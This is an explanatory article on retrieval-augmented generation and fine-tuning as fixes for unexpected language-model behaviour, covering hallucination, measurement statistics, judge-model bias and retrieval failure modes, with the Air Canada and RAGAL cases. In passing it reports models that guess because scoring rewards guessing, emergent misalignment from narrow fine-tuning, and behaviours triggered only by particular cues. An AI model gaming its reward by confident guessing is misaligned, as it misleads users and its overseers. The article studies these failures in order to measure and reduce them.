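# Retrieval augmentation and fine-tuning as remedies for unexpected model behaviour, and the failures that remain

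## What retrieval and fine-tuning change in a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next and picks one. Companies have built these models into customer-service chats, legal research tools and medical software, where they sometimes produce output that nobody planned. The two usual remedies are retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which places relevant documents, such as web search results, in the model's input before it answers, and fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further. Both often make the failure they target rarer, but some failures remain, and each remedy can introduce new ones.

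In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer because the airline's support chatbot had said that customers could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The airline's actual policy ruled out requests after the flight. Output like this is unexpected behaviour if the developer did not intend it and testing before release did not predict it. This definition excludes intended behaviour, such as avoiding the subject of rival airlines on the developer's instructions, and known defects, which testers found but the company shipped anyway.

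The invented rule is also a hallucination, meaning a claim stated as fact that is false or that its cited source does not support. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, an article on how people and language models reason together, separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict the real world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the supplied text. When a document gives a wrong date, a summary that copies it is false despite being faithful, and a summary that silently corrects it is unfaithful. Readers therefore need to know which kind the researchers counted to interpret a hallucination rate.

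A model abstains when it replies that the answer is unknown or not in the documents, and refuses when it declines a request because it is harmful, such as a request for working malware. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, when it should have abstained. A repair can raise abstention while lowering refusal, or the reverse, so a single count of "declined to answer" hides both changes.

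### Weights and input text

Retrieval changes the text a language model is given, and fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The model's answer depends on both. The text includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the latest question and any documents. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the term RAG, calls the weights parametric memory and the searchable documents non-parametric memory. Faults can start in either. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* separates hallucinations induced by a vague or misleading prompt from those that come from the model itself.

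Developers can use training to move knowledge from retrieved text into the model system itself. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model receives retrieved evidence and a second copy, without the evidence, is trained to match the first copy's predictions. The training changes only a small added memory. Afterwards the system can reuse the retrieved knowledge without searching for it again.

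### How a RAG pipeline works

Before any user types a question, someone splits the document collection into short passages, or chunks. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. A small chunk isolates the relevant sentence but may separate a rule from its exception, while a large chunk includes irrelevant text.

An index then makes the chunks searchable. In Lewis and colleagues' system, a neural network turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content. A second network does the same for the question. The system scores each chunk by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, then passes on the k highest-scoring chunks. An older method, BM25, scores chunks by the words they share with the question.

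Next the system joins the retrieved chunks, the question and an instruction into one input, and the model generates a response from it. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, give a compact formula for this last step, written here with a plus sign for the joining of texts:

r = G(i + D + q)

G is the language model, i the instruction (for example, to answer only from the documents below), D the set of retrieved documents, q the question and r the response. In the experiments, D held the top five paragraphs that BM25 found in English Wikipedia. Without retrieval, the formula becomes r = G(i′ + q), where i′ is an instruction that does not mention documents. Fine-tuning replaces G with a new function and can leave the input in brackets unchanged.

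The two remedies were combined at the start. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned the generator and the question encoder together, so their RAG was itself a fine-tuning method. An and colleagues instead attached a retriever to existing chat models without changing the models' weights.

### Three kinds of fine-tuning

The simplest kind of fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples. A developer collects inputs paired with good outputs, and training adjusts the weights so that each good output becomes more probable given its input. For example, an airline might use 2,000 past chats in which experienced staff answered customers, and the model would then tend to produce similar replies.

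In preference training, a rater, who can be a person or another model, compares two replies to the same question. The rater might see "Yes, within 90 days" and "I can't find a rule on this; an agent can check", and mark the second as better. Training then makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses the comparisons to adjust the model's weights directly. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first uses them to train a separate scoring model, whose scores then guide the training.

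In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is therefore both reinforcement learning and preference training. The scorer can be a short program that gives one point if the reply cites a clause that exists in the airline's conditions of carriage and zero otherwise. A developer who writes that rule should expect replies that cite real clauses, including some that are irrelevant to the question.

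A scoring rule can teach a model to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, which is more than the 0 points for "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so abstaining scores higher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* about the tests that developers use to choose between models, but the arithmetic is the same for a training reward. Their example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy on it than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made many fewer errors.

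### One question, three systems

Suppose an airline doesn't accept requests for bereavement fares after travel, and a customer writes: "I flew to my grandmother's funeral last week. Can I still get the bereavement fare?"

The plain model receives only a general instruction and the question. Its weights reflect travel pages from many airlines with different rules, so "Yes, you have 90 days" is a plausible continuation whether or not this airline has such a rule. The output may also be correct, and repeating the question may produce both correct and incorrect answers, since each output is drawn from a distribution. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, the output was sometimes 2 and sometimes 3.

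With retrieval, the system finds the chunk on bereavement fares and places it above the question. A likely continuation now answers no and restates the rule that customers must apply before they travel. The reply can link to the page so the customer can check the answer. If the airline changes the rule, someone can edit the page and update the index without retraining the model.

The fine-tuned model has learned from the 2,000 staff chats but has no policy page in its input. If several of those chats dealt with late requests, the model is now more likely to answer "no", in the staff's tone. If the rule then changes, the old answer persists until someone retrains the model. If none of the chats did, the training has mostly taught the model the staff's tone, and it may now state the invented 90 days more convincingly.

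### Three meanings of "stabilise"

A developer who reports that a remedy has stabilised a model could mean that the failure is rarer, that the model behaves the same across rewordings and contexts, or that it behaves the same after updates. A system can pass a test for one of these and fail tests for the others.

How often failures occur is the easiest change to measure, by putting the same questions to the system before and after the repair and counting the failures. Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, one from their RAG model and one from BART, a similar text generator without retrieval. Evaluators judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of cases, the BART clue more factual in 7.1%, and both poor in a further 17.7%. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) gave ten language models a single retrieved paragraph per question and found marked gains in accuracy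 for the smaller ones. The direction of the effect is well supported, but these models are old and mostly small, so its size can't be assumed to hold for a current system.

Checking whether a model behaves the same way across rewordings and contexts needs a different test. The tester asks the bereavement question formally, then with spelling mistakes, then forty messages into a conversation about lost luggage. A low average failure rate does not show that the behaviour is consistent, because the remaining failures may all occur with one phrasing that the test set hardly contains. Context alone can undo a trained behaviour. An and colleagues found that safety training that held without documents did not necessarily hold once documents were in the input.

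An update can be, for example, a new document collection, a new model version from the supplier or another round of fine-tuning. Lewis and colleagues tested a change of document collection. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, built an index from Wikipedia as it stood at each date, and asked the model who held each post. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With mismatched indexes, accuracy was 12% and 4%. The answers therefore followed the documents, but about three in ten were wrong even with the matching index, and this error rate barely changed between the two dates. The experiment kept the model fixed and used one question template, so it does not show how changing the model or rewording the questions would affect the answers.

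### Why developers expected the remedies to work, and why neither guarantees an output

Retrieval can supply facts that a model did not learn in training. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, a model that has had only its initial training on a large body of text should hallucinate on at least the share of facts that appeared exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. One airline's rule on late bereavement claims may well be such a fact. Retrieval adds the rule to the input when the model needs it. Lewis and colleagues also expected retrieval to let developers revise the knowledge directly and readers inspect it.

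The response is still a matter of probability. Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of such systems, writes the chance of an answer y to an input x as

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(y | x, dᵢ) · P(dᵢ | x)

where the sum runs over the retrieved documents dᵢ, each weighted by its relevance score. Take invented numbers. The current policy page has weight 0.8 and makes the correct answer 95% likely; an old blog post has weight 0.2 and makes it 30% likely. The chance of a correct answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82, so among 10,000 customers with this question about 1,800 get a wrong reply. A pipeline that puts all its documents into one input has no such sum, but it still draws the reply from a distribution. A developer can make the system always take the most probable token, which makes the output more repeatable. The most probable continuation can still be false.

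The weights also continue to influence the output after retrieval. On a standard set of search questions, Lewis and colleagues' model was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. This helps when the weights are right, but it also means the model can give answers that the documents do not support, which is reason enough to doubt any supplier that advertises a RAG tool as "hallucination-free".

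However, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that never hallucinates because it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The argument is sound, but it depends on the model abstaining, and retrieval does not make it do so. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. A search also does little to prevent errors such as miscounting letters.

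Fine-tuning looked promising because, after a first round of training that rewards plausible continuations, later rounds can directly reward the replies developers want. This has worked to a degree. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Fine-tuning cannot cover everything that users will type. The 2,000 staff chats are a sample of past customers, and the next customer may write in another language, paste in a rival airline's policy or ask about a pet's funeral. Kalai and colleagues list this mismatch among the causes of error. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare enough in training text to trip some models. Because the same weights serve every input, a change made for one kind of question can also alter answers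 to others. *From Lookups to Lessons* reports that its added memory broke 21% fewer of the model's correct answers than a rival design did, but it still broke some. Fine-tuning can have far worse side effects, such as emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

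## Diagnosing the failure and measuring it before any remedy

Suppose the airline's staff report that the chatbot "invents policies". A developer can't tell from this how often it happens or which remedy would help, since a missing document, a badly trained model and a wrong server setting can all produce the same invented figure of 90 days. The developer also needs to measure the failure rate before the repair to have something to compare the repaired system with.

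### Turning a complaint into a rate

The developer starts by writing down what counts as a failure, for example "the reply states a fare rule that is not in the airline's current conditions of carriage". Some replies are hard to classify, such as last year's rule, the right rule without its exception, or "I don't know" about a rule that is on the website. The "I don't know" is an abstention and needs its own count, because otherwise a repair that makes the chatbot abstain on every question will look like a success.

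The definition of failure can change which system looks worse. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counted failures in three ways: harmful replies only, those plus replies that failed to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, which only the broadest count includes. Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, which the narrowest count leaves out.

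The developer should draw the questions at random from real conversations. Complaints are a poor sample because a customer who believed the invented rule had no reason to complain. If 2% of questions concern bereavement fares, a random sample of 500 will include about ten. The developer can add more questions about bereavement fares, as long as they are weighted back down to 2% when calculating the overall rate.

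Each question needs several runs and several wordings. According to an article in ACM Queue, a model may get a fact wrong in 1% of its samples, which repeating the question can reveal, or on 1% of the plausible ways of asking for it, which only rewording can reveal. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to see whether the model refused. A single run matched the majority verdict of the 20 only 92.5% of the time, and three runs matched it 95% of the time. It is better to calculate a failure rate from every run, though, because under a majority verdict a prompt that fails in four runs out of 20 would count as safe.

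Tests need repeating even when the model is set to always take the most probable token. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, notes that output still varies at this setting, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. The guide also recommends splitting the test questions into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final measurement. It covers tests of capability, but the split matters just as much for repairs, because a developer who adjusts the chatbot until it passes 50 known questions has learned little about how it will handle new ones.

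### How many answers are enough

If a chatbot fails on a share p of questions, the chance of no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in n such answers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Three hundred correct answers in a row do not rule out a failure rate close to 1%. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of answering all 300 questions correctly, and one that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance. At a 1% failure rate, an airline whose chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month should expect 500 wrong answers.

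*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to public sets of harmful requests. A model that gives no harmful reply to 520 prompts could still have a true harmful-reply rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were 0.1%, the model would have a 73.1% chance of passing a set of 313 prompts with no harmful reply. Bringing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts.

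Any failure in the sample raises the number of trials needed to show that a failure rate is low. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying reinforcement-learning policies, calculates that showing with 90% confidence that a failure rate is under 5% takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. The tester has to fix the number in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good enough weakens the guarantee.

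Comparing two rates takes more answers than putting a limit on one. By the usual formula, detecting a fall from 4% to 2% with 80% probability takes about 1,140 answers before the repair and the same number after it. Asking the same questions both times can lower this number.

All these figures assume independent trials. If thirty questions are asked ten times each and none of the 300 answers shows the failure, the upper limit on the failure rate for questions outside the set is nearer 10% than 1%, because the answers cover only thirty questions. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends statistical models that estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between questions, and it tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

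### When another model marks the answers

Few teams can read thousands of replies, so many have a second language model, the judge, mark each one correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity is the share of correct replies that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect replies that it rejects. On average the judge reports

reported accuracy = a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity)

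where a is the true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. Suppose a repair raises a chatbot's true accuracy from 70% to 90%. This judge reports 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% before the repair and 84% after it, so a gain of 20 points looks like 12. Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can undo the distortion:

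true accuracy = (reported accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The distortion is worse when failures are rare. If a repair halves the failure rate from 2% to 1%, a better judge, with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.9, reports a fall from 6.7% to 5.9%, because most of the replies it rejects are correct. Having a person read every rejected reply removes these false alarms but does not catch the failures that the judge accepted.

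So far the judge's scores have at least moved in the right direction, but they may not if the repair also changes the judge's error rates. Replies that quote and link to a document look more authoritative, so the judge may accept more wrong ones. Suppose accuracy stays at 70%, but the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The judge then reports 81% instead of 72%, a false gain of nine points. If the developer corrects both scores with the old error rates, the false gain grows to 15 points.

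Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error of this kind in real data. On a set of biology exam questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. A method that used human-marked answers from each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead. A similar error could arise when comparing one system before and after a repair, because the repair also changes the replies that the judge has to mark.

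Lee and colleagues argue that their correction stays unbiased even when the human-marked replies and the test replies come from different distributions. This requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both, and in Fiedler's biology result they clearly differed. It is safer to have people mark a sample of replies from before the repair and another from after it, without telling them which is which. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a very large test set, it took about 200 human-marked replies to get an uncertainty range less than ten points wide, so two such samples would require about 400.

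### Finding the cause

Once the developer has measured the failure rate, they can look for the cause. The table lists five causes, with a test for each. Two of the tests use an oracle document, meaning one known to contain the answer. The tester puts it directly in the input, so a failed search cannot be the cause.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Remedy that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
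| Configuration fault | Record the exact text and settings that reach the model, and compare them with the intended ones | Text is missing or a setting is wrong, and the failure stops after correction | Correct the setting; leave the model alone |
| Missing knowledge | Ask with no documents, then with an oracle document | Wrong without the document, right with it | Add retrieval, or repair the search and the document collection |
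| Evidence present but unused | Confirm that the evidence is in the input, then supply the oracle document alone | Wrong with the evidence in the full input; often right with the oracle document alone | Supply fewer documents or reorder them; fine-tune the model to use documents |
| Guessing instead of abstaining | Ask questions that no document answers, and tell the model to abstain if unsure | Specific answers, often different on each run | Add a rule outside the model, choose a model that abstains, or fine-tune with a reward for abstaining |
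| Unwanted learned behaviour | Give the same inputs to the model as it was before its last fine-tuning | Only the later version fails, even where the input contains all the facts | Return to the earlier version or fine-tune again; retrieval is unlikely to help |

The configuration check comes first because it is cheap and because a wrong setting can imitate any of the other four causes.

To diagnose the bereavement fare error, the tester pastes the airline's policy page above the question. If the chatbot now answers correctly, the rule had not been reaching the model, either because the system has no retrieval or because some stage of its pipeline lost the page. If the page was already in the input and the chatbot still offered 90 days, adding more documents is unlikely to help.

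A tester can check for guessing by asking about something that does not exist, such as a discount for travelling beekeepers. A chatbot that describes the discount is guessing. Details that change from run to run, such as the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, are another sign of guessing.

A learned behaviour shows up as a difference between versions of the model. If the fine-tuned chatbot rejects every late claim, even those allowed by the policy page in its context, and the earlier version does not, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. Some learned behaviours appear only when the input contains particular cues, so an ordinary sample can miss them.

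A failure can also have two causes at once. The policy page may be missing from the index, and the model may also guess whenever it finds nothing. Adding the page then fixes the answer to the bereavement question but not the beekeepers' discount, so the developer should rerun all the tests after each change.

### The RAGAL case

Mușetoiu (2026), in *RAGAL*, makes the strongest case that many apparent model failures are engineering faults. RAGAL is a RAG assistant for the technical-support team of AFIR, a Romanian government agency that finances rural investment. It searches old support tickets and manuals, then drafts answers and database corrections for staff to check. The agency could not send its data outside, so the team built the assistant with small models on a single laptop. When the answers were poor, the small models seemed the most likely cause.

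The team's test had 21 questions with 27 automatic checks, such as whether the answer cited a source or admitted not knowing. With a fine-tuned search model, the assistant passed 20 of the 27 checks (74%). The team then replaced personal details in the tickets with placeholders, which raised the score to 23 (85%) because the language model no longer copied a previous applicant's details into new drafts. The team also added a check for leaked names to each question, bringing the total to 48. After further repairs to the search, the server settings and the instructions, the assistant passed all 48.

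One of the faults was in the server, where nobody had set the limit on input length, so it used a default of about 4,000 tokens. The assistant's instructions took up about 2,000 of these, and adding the retrieved documents often pushed the input over the limit. The server cut the excess without warning from the beginning of the input, which held the instructions and the best-ranked documents. The assistant introduced itself despite instructions not to, ignored its restrictions and once answered in the wrong language. The team attributed this to a weak model until they set the limit explicitly and the symptoms disappeared.

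The team found this fault by replaying two real support requests, which exposed three defects that the 21 questions had missed. One request was nearly identical to an earlier ticket. The search had ranked that ticket first or second, but a rule that favoured manuals put eight manual excerpts above it, and the answer never mentioned the ticket. The team fixed this by guaranteeing the best matches a place at the start of the input. The other request had no precedent, and the model adapted a script from a different operation and invented the name of a database table. The team then instructed the model to show the nearest precedents and state their limits, and it did so when they replayed the request.

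At least one failure came from the model rather than the engineering. One candidate, a community variant of Qwen, invented a legal ceiling of 1 million euros despite instructions not to guess. The team rejected it and chose a model that expressed uncertainty.

The evidence for the input-length fault is convincing, since changing one setting removed the symptoms. The rise to 100% is weaker evidence because the team made several changes before the last run, including adding 87 procedure sheets, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. An earlier run had already scored 81%, so the scores do not form a clean sequence. The team could also see the test questions while repairing the system. Even if the 21 questions had been a fresh random sample, answering them all correctly would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 13%.

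The project also had trouble with its judge, a much larger model that compared the assistant's drafts with what human operators had done. The judge's first instructions penalised the assistant for proposing a correction instead of carrying it out, although it had no permission to carry anything out. This produced a hallucination rate of 60%, which proved unreliable when a person checked 20 verdicts. After the team changed the instructions, a person checked 21 verdicts and found about 76% of them sound.

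Large developers also mistake configuration faults for changes in a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two other bugs overlapped with it, one of which put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Users saw what looked like a random decline in quality. The company's evaluations missed it, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

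Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two problems from spring 2026. A bug in the company's coding tool deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made the model seem forgetful. Separately, the company had added an instruction to keep replies short, after several weeks of testing showed no harm. Engineers later removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that this line had lowered performance by 3%.

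## Where answers still go wrong after retrieval is added

Suppose the tests pointed to missing knowledge, and the airline now runs a search that places its policy pages above each customer's question. The chatbot will still get some answers wrong. The search may miss the right passage, or a later step may cut it or bury it among others. The model may ignore a passage it receives, or the passage may contradict what the model learned in training. The model may also answer when no retrieved document contains the answer.

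### Splitting the error rate

To work out how much a better search could help, a developer can separate the questions for which the evidence reaches the model from the rest:

error rate = f × m + (1 − f) × g

Here f is the share of questions for which the evidence reaches the model, m is the share of those that the model still answers wrongly, and g is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly. Without evidence, the model can also abstain or answer correctly from its weights.

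In an invented example, the evidence reaches the model for 90% of questions, the model misuses it in 8% of those cases, and it answers wrongly 60% of the time when the evidence is missing. The error rate is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 13.2%. If a better search delivers the evidence for 95% of questions, the error rate falls to 10.6%. Even a perfect search would leave an error rate of 8%, because the model would still misuse the evidence that often. If the developer instead keeps the original search and gets the model to abstain more, so that it answers wrongly only 30% of the time when the evidence is missing, the error rate falls to 10.2%, slightly lower than with the 95% search.

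The formula treats m as fixed, but in practice the easiest way to raise f is to retrieve more passages, and a longer input may be harder for the model to use. With f at 95%, a rise in m from 8% to 10.7% cancels the whole gain from raising f.

### The search misses the passage

A retrieval pipeline can discard evidence before the search begins, and the search then cannot find it. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran a simple pipeline 56 times on the same 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, changing the settings between runs. The pipeline split 20,958 paragraphs into chunks and discarded fragments shorter than about 20 tokens. This removed the answers to 23 of the 500 questions with 80-token chunks, and to three with 140-token chunks. A short last line on a fare page, such as "Not available after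 travel", could be lost in the same way.

A customer's wording can also make the search miss relevant passages. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) altered test questions by making them more formal, padding them with unnecessary detail, making them vaguer, or putting typing errors into 10% or 25% of the words. They made five versions of each question for each kind of change. On questions that people had typed into Google, the best of their four search methods, a neural one called BGE, placed 64.6% of the relevant passages in its top five results with the original wording. Formal wording lowered this to 61.7%, padding to 55.1% and vagueness to 51.6%. Typing errors lowered it to 50.0% when they affected 10% of the words and to 34.4% when they affected 25%. On biomedical questions, padding lowered the figure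 for BM25, the word-matching method, from 45.2% to 25.0%, presumably because the extra words matched irrelevant passages.

To test reading separately from search, the team also gave the right documents to three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The models then mostly coped with the milder typing errors, so those errors had lowered accuracy by disrupting the search. Correcting the spelling first is an obvious fix, though Perçin and colleagues warn that spell-checkers handle specialist terms poorly. Padding is harder to fix, because it sharply lowered accuracy on the biomedical questions even when the models had the right documents. The figures for vague wording probably overstate the problem, because GPT-4o wrote those versions under an instruction to make the questions unclear, and an unclear question may have no single right passage.

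The index can also return the wrong text, for example because it is out of date. Muthyam imitated this by replacing each retrieved chunk with a random one, with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. As the probability rose from 10% to 30%, the share of questions for which the search returned the source paragraph fell from 71.1% to 56.1%, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer fell from 42.1% to 33.9%. At all three levels, there were about 62 exact matches for every 100 inputs that contained the answer. The random chunks therefore seem to have done harm mainly by displacing the evidence, rather than by confusing the model. Outdated text, such as last year's fare rules, would be more confusing than a random paragraph, so a real index with outdated pages could do worse than this test suggests.

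### The passage is found but cut or buried

Retrieving more chunks in Muthyam's pipeline appeared to improve the search but made the answers worse. The figures below are averages over the runs without random replacements.

| Chunks retrieved | Source paragraph found | Answer present in the input | Answer exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% |
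| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% |

Increasing the number of chunks from three to five raised f by about five points. But among the inputs that contained the answer, exact matches fell from about 64% to 46%, so m rose by far more than f did. A developer who tracked only the search results would have chosen five chunks.

Muthyam suggests several explanations, including that extra text distracts the model and that the software cut off part of the input. The detailed results point towards the second of these. The model, FLAN-T5-base, is small and old, and the software limited its input to 512 tokens. The question came after the documents, so it would have been lost if the software trimmed overlong inputs from the end, as such software usually does. With five chunks of 120 tokens, the assembled documents contained the answer 81.8% of the time, but the model got only 19.6%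 of answers exactly right. With five chunks of 140 tokens, it got 45.4% right. Distraction does not easily explain why the slightly shorter chunks did so much worse.

The experiment shows that answers can get worse even as coverage improves. The Romanian support assistant RAGAL had a similar fault when its server cut off the start of long inputs. The experiment is only weak evidence that more text distracts current models, which accept much longer inputs.

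A newer test, *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), asked models questions about small simulated worlds, chess positions and recorded sessions on a Linux computer, and counted their false claims about each. The Linux records, at about 30,000–60,000 characters, tested whether models could find a fact in a long input. When a question asked for a value that was visible in the record, GPT-5.5 was wrong 0.9% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 18.1% and GPT-4o 35.2%. The first two were allowed thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answered and GPT-4o was not, so reading ability alone does not account for all of GPT-4o's higher error rate. Still, the strongest model in the test could almost always find a stated fact in a record of this length.

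### The passage is in the input but unused

Small models often fail to use the documents they are given. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested four models with 360 million to 7 billion weights on 756 questions. Each model first answered every question without documents, and Pandey sorted the questions by whether the model got them right. Each model was also given an oracle document, one known to contain the answer, for every question.

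Qwen2.5 7B, the largest of the four models, gave exactly the right answer to 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong without retrieval when it was given the oracle document, and to 8.0% with an ordinary neural search. On the questions it had got right without retrieval, adding the oracle document lowered its accuracy from 100% to 58.4%, and ordinary search results lowered it to 48.8%.

Sorting the questions by whether the model answered them correctly alone exaggerates both effects. The two groups start at 0% and 100% accuracy by construction, so any change to the input, even a harmless one, can only raise accuracy in the first group and lower it in the second. The net effect across all questions avoids this problem. With search, accuracy rose 8.0 points on the 81.5% of questions the model had got wrong alone and fell 51.2 points on the other 18.5%, an overall loss of about three points (0.815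 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2). With oracle documents, the same calculation gives a gain of 4.2 points.

Pandey then used a program to classify all 2,588 answers that the four models got wrong despite an oracle document. Of the 7B model's wrong answers, 61% had no meaningful overlap with the document. One smaller model, asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, described the peninsula as a large body of water. The 7B model abstained in another 24% of its failures, which the study labels refusals. About 7–8% of failures were partly right, or correct but too wordy to match the reference answer. A manual check of 96 answers agreed with the program's categories 89% of the time.

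These figures probably understate small models' ability. An oracle passage in this study only had to contain the words of the answer. A passage can mention Denmark without saying where Jutland is, and half of the original questions came from a set that often requires facts from two passages. Some of the abstentions may therefore have been correct. Removing the 15% of oracle passages with the lowest relevance scores barely changed the results, but the remaining passages may still have been insufficient. The scoring was strict, and accepting wordy and partial answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The models also ran with compressed weights, which can lower accuracy.

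Another oracle experiment gave a very different result. Perçin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B documents that the makers of a biomedical test had marked as relevant. The correct answer appeared in 71% of its responses, but was missing from the other 29% even with these documents. The two studies used different questions, models and scoring, so nobody can attribute the gap to a single cause. Together they suggest that an 8B model can often use a good document, and they do not support a general rule that retrieval harms models of this size. An airline considering an 8B model should run the oracle test on its own questions.

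Larger models make this mistake less often, but still make it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered correctly when the documents contained enough information. When the documents did not, the models gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained. Some errors occurred because the models failed to combine facts from several passages or to do arithmetic on them. Other apparent errors were faults in the test, where the reference answer disagreed with the source.

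All three models are now old, but the chess questions in Liu and colleagues' test offer a newer comparison. Most of the questions gave the model the whole board, which was all it needed, but one kind hid the board and made the model track the position from a list of moves. GPT-5.5 got 0.3% of about 350 questions wrong when it could reason before answering and 48.3% wrong when it could not. Chess requires more inference than most policy questions, but turning off reasoning to save money can still raise m considerably on questions that combine several rules, such as a bereavement claim on a ticket with two airlines.

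### The documents and the weights disagree

Suppose the model learned during training that the airline accepts late bereavement claims, and the retrieved page forbids them. The model should follow the page. But if the page is an old copy and the model learned the current rule, following the page produces a false answer. Neither the search nor the model can reliably tell from the text alone which case applies. In Lewis and colleagues' experiment with world leaders, the answers mostly followed the documents, so an index from the wrong year produced wrong answers.

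In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for such cases. If a model can answer correctly without documents, it should give the same answer whatever the search returns. If it cannot, it should answer from the documents when they contain the answer and otherwise say that the information is missing. The team tested nine models on 6,000 questions about company filings, economic surveys and housing-programme reports. They deleted the answer from some documents and had a language model translate others into a different language and back.

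Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 met the standard in 64.5% of cases when they altered the question but kept the right document, and in 43.8% when they kept the original question but altered the documents. They conclude that models consistently do worst with altered documents, but Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini scored even lower with documents returned by ordinary search. Each score also combines correct answers with correct abstentions, so a low score could mean that a model copied bad text, guessed, or abstained when it knew the answer.

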